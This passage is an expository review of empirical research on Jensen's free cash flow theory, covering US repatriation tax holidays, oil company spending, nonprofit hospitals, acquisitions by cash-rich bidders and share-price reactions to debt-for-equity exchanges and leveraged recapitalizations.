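Dharmapala and colleagues also tested whether companies had been short of money at home. They found no significant rise in investment among companies that were financially constrained by any of six measures. Companies that had lobbied for the holiday did not invest more either. The companies that brought home $259bn in 2005 had sent $104bn of new capital to their foreign affiliates over 2004 and 2005, which parent companies desperate for cash could not have done.

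These results suggest that, on average, American multinationals were neither short of money nor wasteful. Dharmapala and colleagues also looked separately at roughly the quarter of companies with the most takeover defenses, which protect managers from losing their jobs. Payouts did not rise in this group, so the whole increase came from the other companies. The protected group's capital spending rose by an estimated 29 cents per dollar, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it is unclear what these companies did with the money. If they kept it as cash, that would fit the agency account. It would also fit the idea Blanchard and colleagues drew from the lawsuit awards, that managers hurry to spend a windfall when they fear a takeover, because protected managers had less reason to hurry.

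Investors may have expected some waste too. According to Dharmapala and colleagues, Thomas Brennan and Ramin Baghai found that share prices of companies that later used the holiday fell around the day the Senate approved the final law, especially at companies with weak governance. The tax saving alone should have raised those prices. But five months before, the Senate had passed an earlier version by 92 votes to 5, so investors learned little from the final vote, and the fall is hard to interpret.

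### The dispute over the 2004 results

Faulkender and Petersen (2012), in *Investment and Capital Constraints*, studied the same tax holiday and also found that the average company did not invest more. But they found that financially constrained companies did, and that the repatriated money explained little of the rise in payouts.

Three groups of companies illustrate their objection to the earlier method: those with no low-taxed profits abroad, those that have such profits but leave them there, and those that bring them home. Suppose that after 2003 payouts stay flat in the first group and rise by 2% in the other two. Bringing money home has then made no difference. But a researcher who predicts repatriation from a company's tax position will compare the last two groups with the first and find a 2% effect.

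To avoid this, Faulkender and Petersen estimated the probability P that a company would use the holiday, and set R at 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. They then fitted an equation of the form

investment = α₁P + α₂(R − P) + controls.

If two companies are the same in every respect, including P, but only one brings money home, their predicted investment differs by α₂(1 − P) − α₂(0 − P), which is α₂. This coefficient therefore measures the effect of bringing money home, while α₁ captures whatever else was changing at companies with profits abroad. Faulkender and Petersen argued that the method of Dharmapala and colleagues in effect leaves out the second term.

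Faulkender and Petersen used an equation of the same form for payouts, and the effect nearly disappeared. On average, repatriating companies paid out an extra 9.6% of the money they brought home, which was not statistically different from zero, and the highest estimate for unconstrained companies was 25%. In the most telling check, they repeated the older method on companies that had not used the holiday. The estimated effect was as large as before (0.0195, against 0.0193 for the full sample), though repatriated money could not have funded these companies' payouts.

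Dharmapala and colleagues had allowed for a separate time trend in payouts at companies that used the holiday, and their results did not change. This does not fully answer the objection, because payouts also rose at companies that left their foreign profits abroad. The figure of 60 to 92 cents is therefore probably too high. McBride reports that Brennan also disputed it, in *Repatriated Foreign Earnings Do Not Mainly Go To Shareholder Payouts*, McBride's article for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank.

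The result on constrained companies is less secure. Faulkender and Petersen measured constraint by the share of years from 2000 to 2003 in which a company's investment exceeded its own cash flow. Companies that used the holiday and exceeded their cash flow every year raised their yearly investment by 2.6% of assets more than companies that never exceeded it. That is a large increase, since the average company in the sample invested 7.2% of its assets a year. Constrained companies invested an extra $61.5bn, or 78% of what they brought home. They made up 44% of the companies that used the holiday but held only 27% of the money.

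Extra investment by companies that were short of cash suggests that the tax holiday eased a financing constraint, but the measure would also count a company as constrained if it spent more than it earned because its managers love to expand. Faulkender and Petersen did not examine whether the new projects earned more than they cost. Companies with new projects also had the most reason to use the holiday to bring money home, and some might otherwise have borrowed for those projects. Faulkender and Petersen replied that having unfunded projects is what makes a company constrained.

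Dharmapala and colleagues included the same measure of constraint among their six and found no effect. They also noted that an earlier version of Faulkender and Petersen's work relied on public data in which well under half of American multinationals reported their US capital spending. Whether the holiday helped constrained companies therefore remains in dispute. Neither study found a rise in investment at cash-rich companies with few opportunities, where Jensen's theory predicts waste. Faulkender and Petersen's measure of investment included acquisitions, research and advertising, so it would have captured most kinds of expansion inside the United States.

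### The cash that the 2017 tax law freed

In December 2017 Congress ended the tax on bringing profits home. It replaced the tax with a one-time charge on all the profits that companies had accumulated abroad, at 15.5% for cash and similar assets and 8% for the rest, whether or not they brought the money back. This is a cleaner test than the 2004 holiday because companies did not choose whether to take part and Congress did not tell them how to use the money. But the same law also cut the general corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which gave companies a separate reason to change their plans.

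*U.S. Corporations' Repatriation of Offshore Profits* (Smolyansky, Suarez and Tabova, 2019), a Federal Reserve study, followed the fifteen nonfinancial companies with the most cash abroad, which together held about 80% of the total. American companies as a whole brought home $777bn in 2018. The fifteen raised their share repurchases from $86bn in 2017 to $231bn in 2018, left dividends almost unchanged and reduced their debt by $84bn.

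Their investment also rose, from 2.3% of assets to 2.8%, while investment by other large companies stayed at 1.5%. It had already been rising for several years, so Smolyansky and colleagues could not say how much of the increase came from the law. They noted that the earlier rise was evidence against a financing constraint, because companies that kept increasing investment while their cash was abroad can't have badly needed that cash to invest.

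Albertus, Glover and Levine (2025) used the same kind of confidential government data as Dharmapala and colleagues in a more detailed study, *The Real and Financial Effects of Internal Liquidity*. They estimated that companies could now freely use at least $1.7tn. Over the next two years, companies paid out about 30 cents of each freed dollar, mainly through repurchases, and kept about 48 cents. Capital spending, wages, research and acquisitions in the United States did not rise, even at the companies that seemed most constrained.

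The theory of perfect capital markets explains the missing investment well but does not easily explain the 48 cents, since managers with no use for the money should return it. Jensen would expect managers who dislike asking investors for more money to keep it. Albertus and colleagues tested this by comparing companies with more and less concentrated institutional ownership, reasoning that a few large investors watch managers more closely than many small ones. They found no difference in payouts, retained cash or investment. Since acquisitions did not rise either, they saw no evidence that agency conflicts explained the retained cash.

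This is evidence against a strong form of Jensen's theory, but it is incomplete. Concentrated ownership is a rough measure of how well investors control managers, and in 2004 takeover defenses did predict which companies paid out. Managers who keep cash can also waste it later. Albertus and colleagues extended their study to 2021 and found similar total payouts, but those years include the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave every company a reason to hold more cash.

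They also suggest less worrying explanations. Companies may keep cash as insurance against a bad year. Managers may also pay little attention to how much they hold, either because they neglect shareholders' interests or because it hardly matters. The 2017 law made it cheaper for companies to hold cash by cutting the tax on their interest income relative to what shareholders pay on theirs. If a dollar is worth about as much inside the company as it is paid out, shareholders lose little when managers keep it.

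The nature of the windfall may explain part of the contrast with Germany. American companies kept much of their foreign cash in American bonds, and the tax never stopped empire-building managers from spending it on foreign companies or factories. The reforms of 2004 and 2017 therefore widened managers' choices by less than the dollar amounts suggest, and a lack of waste afterwards is weaker evidence than it would be if the money had been new.

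### Oil money

Oil companies received new money when the price of crude oil rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s. They expected further increases and expanded, but then consumption fell, expectations of higher prices faded, and both interest rates and the cost of drilling went up. By the early 1980s, as Jensen described it, the industry had more reserves, refineries and distribution networks than it needed. Profits were still high because existing wells earned so much, even though new wells were worth less than before. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5bn, 28% of the total for the top 200 American firms in one business magazine's survey.

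The oil industry kept spending heavily on exploration. Jensen cited an analyst's study of 30 large companies that had earned less than 10% before tax on this spending between 1982 and 1984. Estimates of the value of the industry's discoveries ranged from under 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. Companies also bought businesses outside oil. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, Exxon bought the manufacturer Reliance Electric and the office equipment maker Vydec, and Sohio, Arco and Amoco bought mining companies. Jensen counted these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade, though he blamed some of the losses on bad luck because the minerals industry collapsed.

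Jensen saw one benefit in the purchases. When an oil company overpays for a retailer, the retailer's shareholders receive the money and can invest it elsewhere, whereas the labor and equipment used to drill an unprofitable well are lost. An acquisition that is bad for the buyer's shareholders can therefore be less wasteful for the economy than the project it replaces.

An oil price rise brings in cash but also makes drilling more valuable, so it is not a clean cash windfall. A company that expected prices to keep rising had good reason to drill in 1980, and its wells look wasteful only because the price later fell. Low returns in 1982–84 are therefore not enough to show that managers knowingly overspent.

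Jensen reported that John McConnell and Chris Muscarella had studied how share prices responded to announcements of exploration and development budgets between 1975 and 1981. An oil company's share price tended to fall when it announced more spending and rise when it announced less. Industrial companies showed the opposite pattern. An oil company that lacked money for good wells should have gained value when it announced more drilling, so the result favors the explanation that oil companies were wasting money. However, the study doesn't link the price falls to how much cash each company had, and investors may have taken a bigger budget as news that oil was becoming harder to find.

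Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) avoids the problem of drilling prospects by studying the divisions that many oil companies owned in other industries. The oil price fell by about half in 1986, and oil companies lost much of their income. Cheap oil gave the customers of their non-oil divisions no reason to buy less, but the companies cut investment in these divisions significantly more than the median firm in the same industry did. The cuts came mainly in divisions that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985.

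Lamont's evidence that cash itself affects investment is strong, because the fall in oil prices had little bearing on the prospects of the other divisions. But it doesn't show whether the lost investment was worthwhile. The oil companies may have been short of money after 1986 and given up good projects in those divisions, or they may have been using oil profits to support weak divisions, in which case the price fall ended spending that should never have happened. Investment fell most in subsidized divisions, which fits the second explanation a little better, though a young division with good prospects also needs money from its parent.

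### Hospitals without shareholders

Nonprofit hospitals offer a different kind of test because they have no owners who can receive a dividend. Their managers must either spend a surplus or save it. Many of the hospitals hold financial investments, and gains on these investments have little to do with how many patients they treat or how much care those patients need.

Adelino, Lewellen and Sundaram (2015), in *Investment Decisions of Nonprofit Firms*, found that nonprofit hospitals raised capital spending by an average of 10 to 28 cents for every dollar they received from their financial assets. Earlier researchers had found similar increases at companies with shareholders. The hospitals' salaries, perks and executive pay did not respond significantly.

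The similarity counts against one version of the agency account, in which shareholders' demands for payouts hold company managers back. If that were right, managers without shareholders should have spent more of each dollar. Adelino and colleagues also found that hospitals that seemed to overspend on medical procedures did not invest more of their gains, while hospitals that appeared financially constrained did. Both findings suggest that the gains relieved a constraint, in contrast to the German acquisitions.

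Waste is harder to define in a nonprofit hospital than in a company. A company's bad project costs its owners money, and the share price can reflect the loss. A hospital's new wing may never repay its cost and still be worth building for its patients, or it may mainly please the doctors and managers who wanted it. A nonprofit hospital has no share price to help distinguish these cases, so Adelino and colleagues had to infer managers' motives from which hospitals spent more and what they spent the money on. Nonprofit hospitals also can't use Jensen's remedy for companies, which is to borrow and pay out the cash to shareholders, because they have no shareholders.

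## Acquisitions by cash-rich firms

Economists looking for wasted cash have often started with acquisitions, asking whether the bidder's shares do worse on the announcement when the bidder has more cash. Outsiders can judge an acquisition more easily than most corporate spending because it is a single large decision with a public date, and investors put a value on it within hours. Overspending on factories, by comparison, is usually gradual, and the share price moves for many other reasons in the meantime. Managers also have a lot of freedom over acquisitions, since most companies can carry on without buying another one.

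In *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis*, Lang, Stulz and Walkling (1991) studied successful tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from the target's shareholders. They approximated Jensen's free cash flow by combining the bidder's cash flow with its Tobin's Q. A large cash flow is likely to be surplus at a firm with poor opportunities (low Q) but not at a firm with good ones (high Q). In outline, the test fits

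bidder's return = a + b₁ × (cash flow, if Q is low) + b₂ × (cash flow, if Q is high) + controls.

Jensen's theory predicts that returns fall as cash flow rises among low-Q bidders and are roughly unrelated to cash flow among high-Q bidders. Lang and colleagues found that returns fell significantly as cash flow rose among low-Q bidders but not among high-Q bidders, and that the difference between the groups was significant. The results held with several measures of cash flow and with controls for the characteristics of the bidder and the contest.

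The comparison between low-Q and high-Q bidders matters more than the negative coefficient. If cash flow lowered returns only because cash-rich bidders tend to be large and large bidders tend to do worse, returns should have fallen at high Q too. Financing constraints don't explain the pattern well either. As with the German companies, easing a constraint could lower average returns, but it should do so mainly at high-Q firms, which have more good deals available. However, a low Q can also mean that investors already think badly of the managers, in which case the test separated firms more by the quality of their managers than by the quality of their opportunities.

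Hanson (1992), in *Tender Offers and Free Cash Flow*, found that bidders with high free cash flow made takeovers with low benefits in the 1970s. In the 1980s such firms became targets, and their shareholders received higher than average returns. This fits Jensen's view that firms with too much cash can waste it on takeovers, and that taking over such firms can stop the waste.

### Seven cents on the dollar

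A year's cash flow is an imperfect measure of what managers can spend, because they may have paid most of it out. Harford (1999), in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, looked instead at the cash firms had accumulated. Some firms need a large balance, so he first estimated how much cash a firm in a given industry needs to fund its investments and survive a downturn. Models of this kind predict a firm's cash from characteristics such as growth prospects and cash flow volatility, since firms with more of either tend to hold more cash. Excess cash is the firm's actual cash minus the predicted amount.

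Harford studied 487 acquisitions from 1977 to 1993. Cash-rich firms were more likely than others to attempt acquisitions, and their shares did worse when they announced a bid. Bidders lost seven cents in value for every dollar of excess cash they held.

Suppose a company has $1bn in assets and a market value of $1bn. Similar firms normally hold 12% of their assets in cash, which would be $120m, but this one holds $220m, an excess of $100m. When it announces an acquisition, its shares lose $7m, or 0.7%, relative to those of a similar bidder with no excess cash. A single company's shares often move by more than that in a few days for no obvious reason, so the effect is visible only in an average over many deals.

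The seven cents are a loss per dollar of excess cash held, not per dollar spent. If the company used only $50m of its $100m in excess cash on the deal, it lost 14 cents for each dollar it spent. The figure also leaves out any loss that investors had already expected. If they had thought there was a 50% chance of such a deal, half of the loss was already in the share price, and the full loss was $14m.

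Even $14m is well below what Jensen's argument might suggest. Spending the whole $100m on the 5% projects in the earlier example would have destroyed $50m. Either these acquisitions were much better than those projects, or the firms spent only part of their excess cash, or the share price already reflected most of the waste.

Harford's other findings help show that the lost value reflects bad deals. Cash-rich bidders were more likely to buy companies outside their own industries, as several of the lawsuit winners had done. Their targets were less likely to attract other bidders, which suggests that other firms didn't think the targets were worth the price, although a rich bidder may scare rivals away. After the mergers, operating performance fell abnormally.

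The evidence on operating performance is the weakest. Oler (2007), in *Does acquirer cash level predict post-acquisition returns?*, pointed out that Harford's test did not control for the form of payment or for whether the takeover was hostile, and did not show that performance got worse as cash rose. He also noted that Harford found lower announcement returns only for surprise bids. That is less of a problem for the theory, since a bid that investors expect shouldn't move the price much.

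Oler followed 2,226 acquirers from 1972 to 2003 for about two years after each deal. The more cash an acquirer had held, the worse its shares did and the less it earned on its operating assets. He thought investors had overlooked high cash as a warning sign, because announcements rarely mention the bidder's cash balance and textbooks treat cash as a strength. If so, shareholders' loss at the announcement understates their full loss. But shares that were already overpriced would also do badly over the next two years, whatever the quality of the acquisition.

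### Paying in cash or in shares

*Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions* (Lie and Liu, 2018) focuses on the possibility that a bidder's shares are overpriced. Lie and Liu argued that a bidder with plenty of cash can choose how to pay, so if it pays with its own shares, investors may suspect that its managers think the shares are worth less than the market price. The share price then falls even if the acquisition is a good one. Myers and Majluf reasoned the same way about firms that sell new stock.

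Lie and Liu studied 2,785 acquisitions of public companies from 1985 to 2015. The shares of bidders that paid in cash rose by an average of 1.0% over three days. Shares fell by an average of 2.8% for bidders that paid in stock and 2.1% for those that paid in a mixture of the two. Across the whole sample, bidders with more cash earned lower returns, and the decline was steeper than in Harford's data. A bidder with cash equal to 30% of its assets earned about 0.8 percentage points less than one with 10%.

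For deals paid entirely in shares, the same gap in cash was associated with a return about 1.2 points lower. For deals paid entirely in cash, the difference was less than 0.1 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Based on the precision that Lie and Liu report, the true figure for cash deals probably lies between a loss of 0.5 points and a gain of 0.3, which allows for a small loss but not one as large as in share deals. Mixed deals gave the same estimate as the whole sample, but there were only 576 of them, so the result could easily be chance.

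The deals in which managers spent the cash show no sign of waste, which doesn't fit the agency account well. Lie and Liu also found no evidence that firms with more cash were more likely to make acquisitions, however they paid.

They then tested their explanation by comparing market prices with estimates of underlying value. Bidders that paid in shares looked more overvalued than those that paid in cash. The link between overvaluation and cash holdings was statistically significant under one way of calculating the margin of error but not under another. Later share prices gave clearer evidence. Among bidders that paid in shares, those in the top quarter by cash holdings returned about 25 percentage points less over the following year than those with less cash, after adjusting for the returns of similar firms.

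Lie and Liu found that operating performance after an acquisition was better when the bidder had held more cash, significantly so when it had paid at least partly in shares. This counts against the idea that cash-rich bidders waste money, though the improvement disappeared when Lie and Liu chose the comparison firms differently. Their main test compared each bidder with a firm in the same industry that had a similar amount of cash, which cancels out any general weakness of cash-rich firms. That could explain why they didn't find the decline that Oler found. The comparison would also cancel out some of the waste that Jensen predicted, if cash-rich firms that made no acquisitions were wasting money in other ways.

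Two more points weaken the evidence from cash deals against Jensen's theory. Lie and Liu used total cash, not excess cash, so they counted a young drug company saving for its next trials as cash-rich. A cash deal also uses up money that managers might otherwise have spent on something worse. Yook and McCabe (1997), in *Jensen, Myers-Majluf, free cash flow and the returns to bidders*, noted that Jensen's theory would therefore predict positive returns to acquisitions that use up excess cash. An investor who expects a manager to lose 50 cents of every dollar should be pleased by a deal that loses only 10 cents. Lie and Liu acknowledged this possibility and relied on the operating results to address it.

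### Did cash-rich bidders improve?

*Cash-rich acquirers do not always make bad acquisitions* (Gao and Mohamed, 2018) proposes instead that a large cash balance is often a sign of good plans. A firm that has trouble raising outside money will save if its managers know of a valuable opportunity ahead. Investors can see the cash but don't know when the opportunity will come. If they put the chance of an acquisition at p and its value at V, the shares should rise by (1 − p)V on the announcement, and the rise should be larger for bidders that saved more because they expected a better deal.

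Gao and Mohamed estimated excess cash much as Harford had, for 2,423 American deals from 1984 to 2012. In their simplest test, as in his, returns fell as excess cash rose. They then used public data to estimate which firms investors would have expected to make an acquisition. Among the bidders that investors would not have expected, returns rose modestly with excess cash, by 0.44 percentage points for each standard deviation.

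For 1984–1993, close to Harford's period, unexpected bidders with more cash did worse, as he had found, but the relation turned slightly positive for 1994–2001 and strongly positive for 2002–2012. Gao and Mohamed attributed the change to firms' growing need for precautionary cash and to closer oversight of managers after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law on corporate governance and accounting.

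They expected the benefit to be greatest at firms that had trouble raising money. Among bidders that scored high on an index of financing constraints, a typical difference in cash was associated with a return 2.9 points higher. Cash-rich bidders in this group also earned 16.9 points a year more on their assets after the deal than cash-poor ones. A gap that large is hard to believe, because the average return on assets for all the merged firms was 8.5% and the equivalent gap among British bidders was 3.8 points. The British sample of 564 deals did show the same positive relation between cash and returns, so the American result is less likely to be a chance finding.

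The claim that cash-rich bidders improved after 1993 conflicts with Lie and Liu's result. Their sample covers most of the same years, and they found a stronger negative relation than Harford did. Gao and Mohamed's result for all bidders agrees with Lie and Liu's, but the two studies explain it differently. Gao and Mohamed's positive finding depends on how they sorted expected bidders from unexpected ones. They controlled for the share of the price that bidders paid in cash, but did not test whether the effect of excess cash differed between cash deals and share deals. Lie and Liu did not separate deals that investors expected from those they didn't, so neither study shows that its explanation holds under the other's test.

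Gao and Mohamed did find waste where oversight was weak. When the chief executive also chaired the board and the firm had little trouble raising money, unexpected bidders with more excess cash did worse, by about 2 points for the typical difference in cash. They did not find this when they measured oversight by takeover defenses. However, *Cash holdings, corporate governance, and acquirer returns* reports that takeover defenses went with significantly lower bidder returns among cash-rich firms but not among cash-poor ones, and that excess cash on its own had no significant effect. Jensen's theory concerns managers whom shareholders cannot easily control, so separating bidders by oversight is a fairer test of it than averaging over all of them.

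### Cash in good times and bad

If cash relieves financing constraints, it should matter most when outside money is scarce. Erel, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Corporate Liquidity, Acquisitions, and Macroeconomic Conditions*, used recessions to test this because managers, who choose how much cash to hold, don't control when the economy weakens. The study, published in a journal in 2021, covers 47,378 acquisitions in 36 countries from 1997 to 2014.

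Erel and colleagues found that when a firm's cash rose by 14% of its assets, its chance of making an acquisition that year rose by 3.8 percentage points. On average, firms made at least one acquisition in 24% of years. Unlike Lie and Liu, Erel and colleagues included private targets and compared each firm with itself in other years, which may be why they found an effect.

Acquisitions became rarer when economic growth was unusually low, but less so at firms with plenty of cash. This pattern held for firms with a poor credit rating or none. Firms with good ratings, which can generally borrow even in a recession, did not make fewer acquisitions when growth was low. This is good evidence that cash lets some firms make deals they could not otherwise finance.

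Cash-rich bidders also had lower announcement returns in this sample. Erel and colleagues explained that lower returns don't necessarily indicate waste, because cash can let a constrained firm make extra deals that are worse than its others but still worth making. They also found signs of waste, however. Additional cash raised the likelihood of diversifying acquisitions more than that of same-industry acquisitions, and returns were lower when the economy was strong and money was easy to raise. They concluded that firms hold cash as insurance against bad times, but that doing so leads to poorer acquisitions in good times.

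The studies differ in ways that affect their results:

| Study | Deals | Measure of cash | Treatment of payment | Bidder's return as cash rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harford | 487, from 1977–1993 | Excess over a predicted level | Controls for all-cash deals | Falls |
| Lie and Liu | 2,785, from 1985–2015 | Total cash over assets | Separate tests for cash, shares and mixtures | Falls in share deals, flat in cash deals |
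| Gao and Mohamed | 2,423, from 1984–2012 | Excess over a predicted level | Controls for the percentage paid in cash | Falls overall, rises for unexpected bidders after 1993 |
| Erel and colleagues | 47,378 in 36 countries, from 1997–2014 | Total cash over assets | Not separated in the main tests | Falls |

The evidence that cash-rich bidders destroyed value is strongest for American deals before 1994. Lang and colleagues' earlier test supports Harford's result, and Gao and Mohamed reproduced it with their own method. In later deals, returns still tend to be lower for bidders with more cash, but overpriced shares and the easing of financing constraints are both plausible explanations. Waste probably continues at firms where managers face little oversight, but the evidence no longer supports the view that the typical cash-rich bidder is wasteful.

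### Why bidders' returns are hard to interpret

Firms in these studies did not receive their cash at random. A manager who saves for a good acquisition and a manager who has run out of ideas both end up with a lot of cash, and a model of normal holdings does not distinguish them. Each study therefore measures an average across both kinds of manager, and their proportions may have changed since the 1980s. Data from recessions help test whether cash relieves financial constraints, but they do not show why a particular firm had cash when the recession came.

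Investors also use an acquisition announcement to judge the bidder's existing business. Suppose the $1bn company in the earlier example announces an acquisition that will add $10m to its value. Investors take the bid as a sign that its existing business is running out of room to grow, and lower their estimate of that business's value by $17m. The company's market value falls by $7m, as it would if the managers had wasted seven cents of each excess dollar, even though the acquisition was worth making.

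Bhagat, Dong and colleagues tried to correct for this kind of news in tender offers. They also corrected for the chance that an offer fails, which makes the first-day price reflect only part of the potential gain. One of their methods scales up first-day returns to allow for that chance, and the other uses price movements at later events in the contest. With these corrections, the estimated gains from takeovers were much larger, and the researchers could no longer reject the hypothesis that bidders pay fair prices on average. This weakens any claim about the average bidder. It has less bearing on the difference between cash-rich and cash-poor bidders, unless their bids reveal different amounts of news, as Lie and Liu's results for share deals suggest.

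Acquisitions also show only part of what managers do with spare cash. A cash-rich firm that overspends on its existing business or keeps the money does not appear in these samples as a bidder.

Von Beschwitz's German evidence is less affected by the problem that firms choose how much cash they hold. It therefore supports Jensen more strongly than another correlation between cash balances and returns would, even though it comes from one country and one reform.

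## Stock-price reactions to leveraged recapitalizations and other changes in debt

The studies of windfalls and acquisitions mostly test whether managers waste spare cash. Jensen's first evidence that debt limits this waste came from share prices. He expected them to rise when a firm replaced stock with debt and fall when it replaced debt with stock.

In 1986 Jensen reported that shares gained as much as 21.9% over two days when firms replaced common stock with debt, and lost as much as 9.9% when firms replaced debt with common stock. Share prices moved less when a firm's promised payments changed less. *Investment Banking and the Capital Acquisition Process* (Smith, 1986) gathered most of these figures from earlier event studies, and Jensen later extended the list to 32 estimates. The main estimates are below. Several involve preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend before common shareholders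 receive anything. A firm that misses this dividend faces milder penalties than one that defaults on a loan.

| What the firm announced | Announcements | Average two-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Buying back common stock, mostly with new debt | 45 | +21.9% |
| Exchanging new debt for common stock | 52 | +14.0% |
| Exchanging new preferred for common stock | 10 | +8.3% |
| Exchanging new debt for preferred stock | 24 | +3.5% |
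| Raising the dividend | 281 | +1.0% |
| Selling debt for cash (industrial firms) | 248 | −0.2%, not significant |
| Selling common stock for cash (industrial firms) | 215 | −3.0% |
| Exchanging new preferred stock for debt | 9 | −7.7% |
| Exchanging new common stock for debt (earlier study) | 20 | −9.9% |
| Exchanging new common stock for debt (later studies) | 81 | −1.1% |

Jensen counted only three of the 32 estimates as inconsistent with his theory. Smith reported a similar pattern among firms that repaid bonds early. Shares fell by 1.1% at the 72 firms whose debt ratio went down as a result, and rose by 0.9% at the 31 whose ratio went up.

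### What the largest figures measure

Most of the exchange figures come from Ronald Masulis's work. *The effects of capital structure change on security prices* (Masulis 1980) studied exchange offers, in which a firm invites investors to swap one of its securities for another. They make a good test because little or no cash enters or leaves the firm, so the swap changes little besides what the firm owes. The 14.0% gain and the 9.9% loss come from his 1983 follow-up. For about 40% of those offers, the returns also include the reaction to a second announcement that gave the detailed terms.

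The 21.9% gain comes from repurchases in which debt made up more than half of the payment. A firm that buys back stock through a public offer usually pays more than the market price, which can raise the share price even if the firm is worth no more. Suppose a firm with 100 shares trading at $10 offers to buy 20 at $12. It pays out $240, leaving 80 shares worth $760, or $9.50 each. If every shareholder accepts, the firm buys a fifth of each holding, and a share is worth 0.2 × $12 + 0.8 × $9.50 = $10, as before. If the owners of only 40 shares accept, the firm buys half of what they offer, and each of those shares is worth 0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × $9.50 = $10.75. The price can therefore rise by 7.5% while the offer is open and then drop to $9.50.

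Jensen acknowledged this problem in a footnote. He said that returns should ideally be measured until the day after an offer closes, and that Rosenfeld's results for the whole period also agreed with the theory. The two-day figure of 21.9% probably still overstates how much debt adds to a firm's value.

Jensen also argued that prices moved more when the commitment was tighter, but the transactions differ in size as well as in how firmly they bind managers. If a hypothetical firm worth $1bn raises its dividend by $2m a year, it promises payments worth $20m at a 10% cost of capital. A 1% rise in its shares is worth $10m, or 50 cents per dollar promised. If it instead swaps $300m of debt for stock and its shares rise by 14%, the gain is $140m, or 47 cents per dollar promised. The larger reaction to debt therefore need not mean that investors trust a promise to lenders more than a promise to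 shareholders.

The results for firms that reduced their debt are weaker. The 9.9% loss comes from 20 offers, and the average loss across 81 offers in later studies was 1.1%. If the tightness of the commitment determined the size of the reaction, replacing debt with common stock should also lower stock prices more than replacing it with preferred stock. In Jensen's longer list it lowered them much less, though there were only nine preferred-stock offers.

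### Four oil companies

Jensen's oil cases avoid mixing firms that have free cash flow with firms that don't, because he had separate reasons to think the industry was spending too much on exploration. In the mid-1980s, four companies announced restructurings with very different plans for the cash.

| Company | Payments to shareholders | Spending plans | Change in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
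| Phillips | Bought back 53% of its stock with $4.5bn of debt and raised its dividend by 25% | Cut capital spending and planned to sell $2bn of assets | +$1.2bn (20%) |
| Unocal | Bought back 52% of its stock with $4.2bn of debt | Planned to cut costs and capital spending | +$2.2bn (35%) |
| Arco | Bought back 25% of its stock for $4bn and raised its dividend by 33% | Cut exploration and development by 35–40% and its workforce by 13% | +$3.2bn (30%) |
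| Diamond Shamrock | Bought back 6% of its stock for $200m and cut its cash dividend by 43% | Raised exploration spending by $100m a year | −2% |

Diamond Shamrock cut its cash dividend by 76 cents a share but promised shareholders 90 cents a year in shares of a new partnership that would own some of its oil and gas fields. Its share price still fell, which fits Jensen's view that investors cared about who controlled the cash. But one company's shares can easily move by 2% in a day for other reasons, so the case mainly shows that a restructuring does not automatically raise the share price.

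Arco's gain is the most useful of the three because the company restructured voluntarily, while Phillips and Unocal were responding to takeover threats. If discoveries were worth 60 to 90 cents per dollar spent, Arco would have saved 10 to 40 cents on each dollar it stopped spending on exploration. At a 10% cost of capital, its $3.2bn gain equals $320m a year for ever. To save that much from exploration alone, Arco would have had to cut it by $800m a year indefinitely, even at 40 cents per dollar. That is possible for a company of its size, but taxes and its other cuts probably contributed too.

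### Leveraged recapitalizations

Phillips and Unocal carried out early versions of the leveraged recapitalization, in which a firm borrows heavily and pays the proceeds to its shareholders while its stock stays publicly traded. Handa and Radhakrishnan (1991), in *An Empirical Investigation of Leveraged Recapitalizations With Cash Payout as Takeover Defense*, studied 42 recapitalizations by takeover targets. The shares rose by an average of 5.52% over two days, and the size of the rise depended mainly on how much cash the firm paid out. Gupta and Rosenthal (1991), in *Ownership Structure, Leverage, and Firm Value*, also found significant gains for shareholders and concluded that the firms' finances fitted Jensen's theory.

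Jensen would expect a link between the payout and the gain, since a bigger payout leaves managers with less to waste. But a bigger payout financed by debt also saves more tax and makes a better counteroffer to a hostile bid. Handa and Radhakrishnan preferred the last explanation, describing the recapitalizations as managers' attempts to outbid the raider. They doubted that these deals always served shareholders in the long run.

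The return of 5.52% is also hard to compare with the figures for exchange offers, because the takeover threat had often already raised the share price. Suppose a firm's shares trade at $50 until a raider appears, then at $65 because investors think a bid of $70 will probably succeed. The firm announces a recapitalization, the raider withdraws, and the shares rise to $68.59. The two-day return is 5.52%, but shareholders are 37% better off than before the raider appeared and slightly worse off than if they had sold to him at $70. The same two-day return is therefore consistent with a recapitalization that created a lot of value or one that only kept managers in their jobs.

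Giddy's *Leveraged Recapitalizations and Exchange Offers*, a New York University teaching page, separates recapitalizations by motive. He judges the price reactions to defensive ones to be positive on average but too varied to support a firm conclusion. For firms that recapitalized without a bidder to fend off, he puts the long-run gain at around 30%, about the same as in a takeover.

All these returns measure what investors expected when they heard the news, before anyone could see whether Phillips would cut its spending as planned. The announcement return would have been just as high if investors had trusted managers who then found other ways to waste money.

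### Taxes

Investors could have expected gains from debt without expecting managers to behave any better, because interest was tax-deductible and the federal corporate tax rate was 46% in the mid-1980s. The simplest estimate of the tax saving, which Giddy also uses, multiplies the firm's new debt by its tax rate. By that estimate, a debt-free firm worth $1bn that borrowed $300m to retire stock would gain $138m, or 13.8% of its value, which is almost exactly the average return on debt-for-common exchanges.

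The same calculation for Phillips gives $2.1bn, more than its entire $1.2bn gain. For Unocal it gives $1.9bn of a $2.2bn gain. These are upper limits, because the calculation treats the debt as permanent and leaves out the tax that lenders pay on their interest. Jensen noted the economist Merton Miller's argument that, once personal taxes are counted, changes in debt should have no tax effect on share prices. Phillips also planned to sell assets, which would have let it repay some of the debt. Even so, taxes could explain a large part of the gains in Jensen's most prominent cases.

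Taxes can't explain all of the price reactions. Neither preferred nor common dividends are deductible, so swapping one stock for the other saves no corporate tax, yet shares rose by 8.3% when firms issued preferred stock to retire common. Shares also rose when firms increased their dividends, contrary to the simple tax theory. By Jensen's count, 14 of the 32 estimates contradict the tax theory. However, the 8.3% figure comes from only ten offers, and we can learn little from the evidence on dividends about how large the tax effect is when a firm takes on debt.

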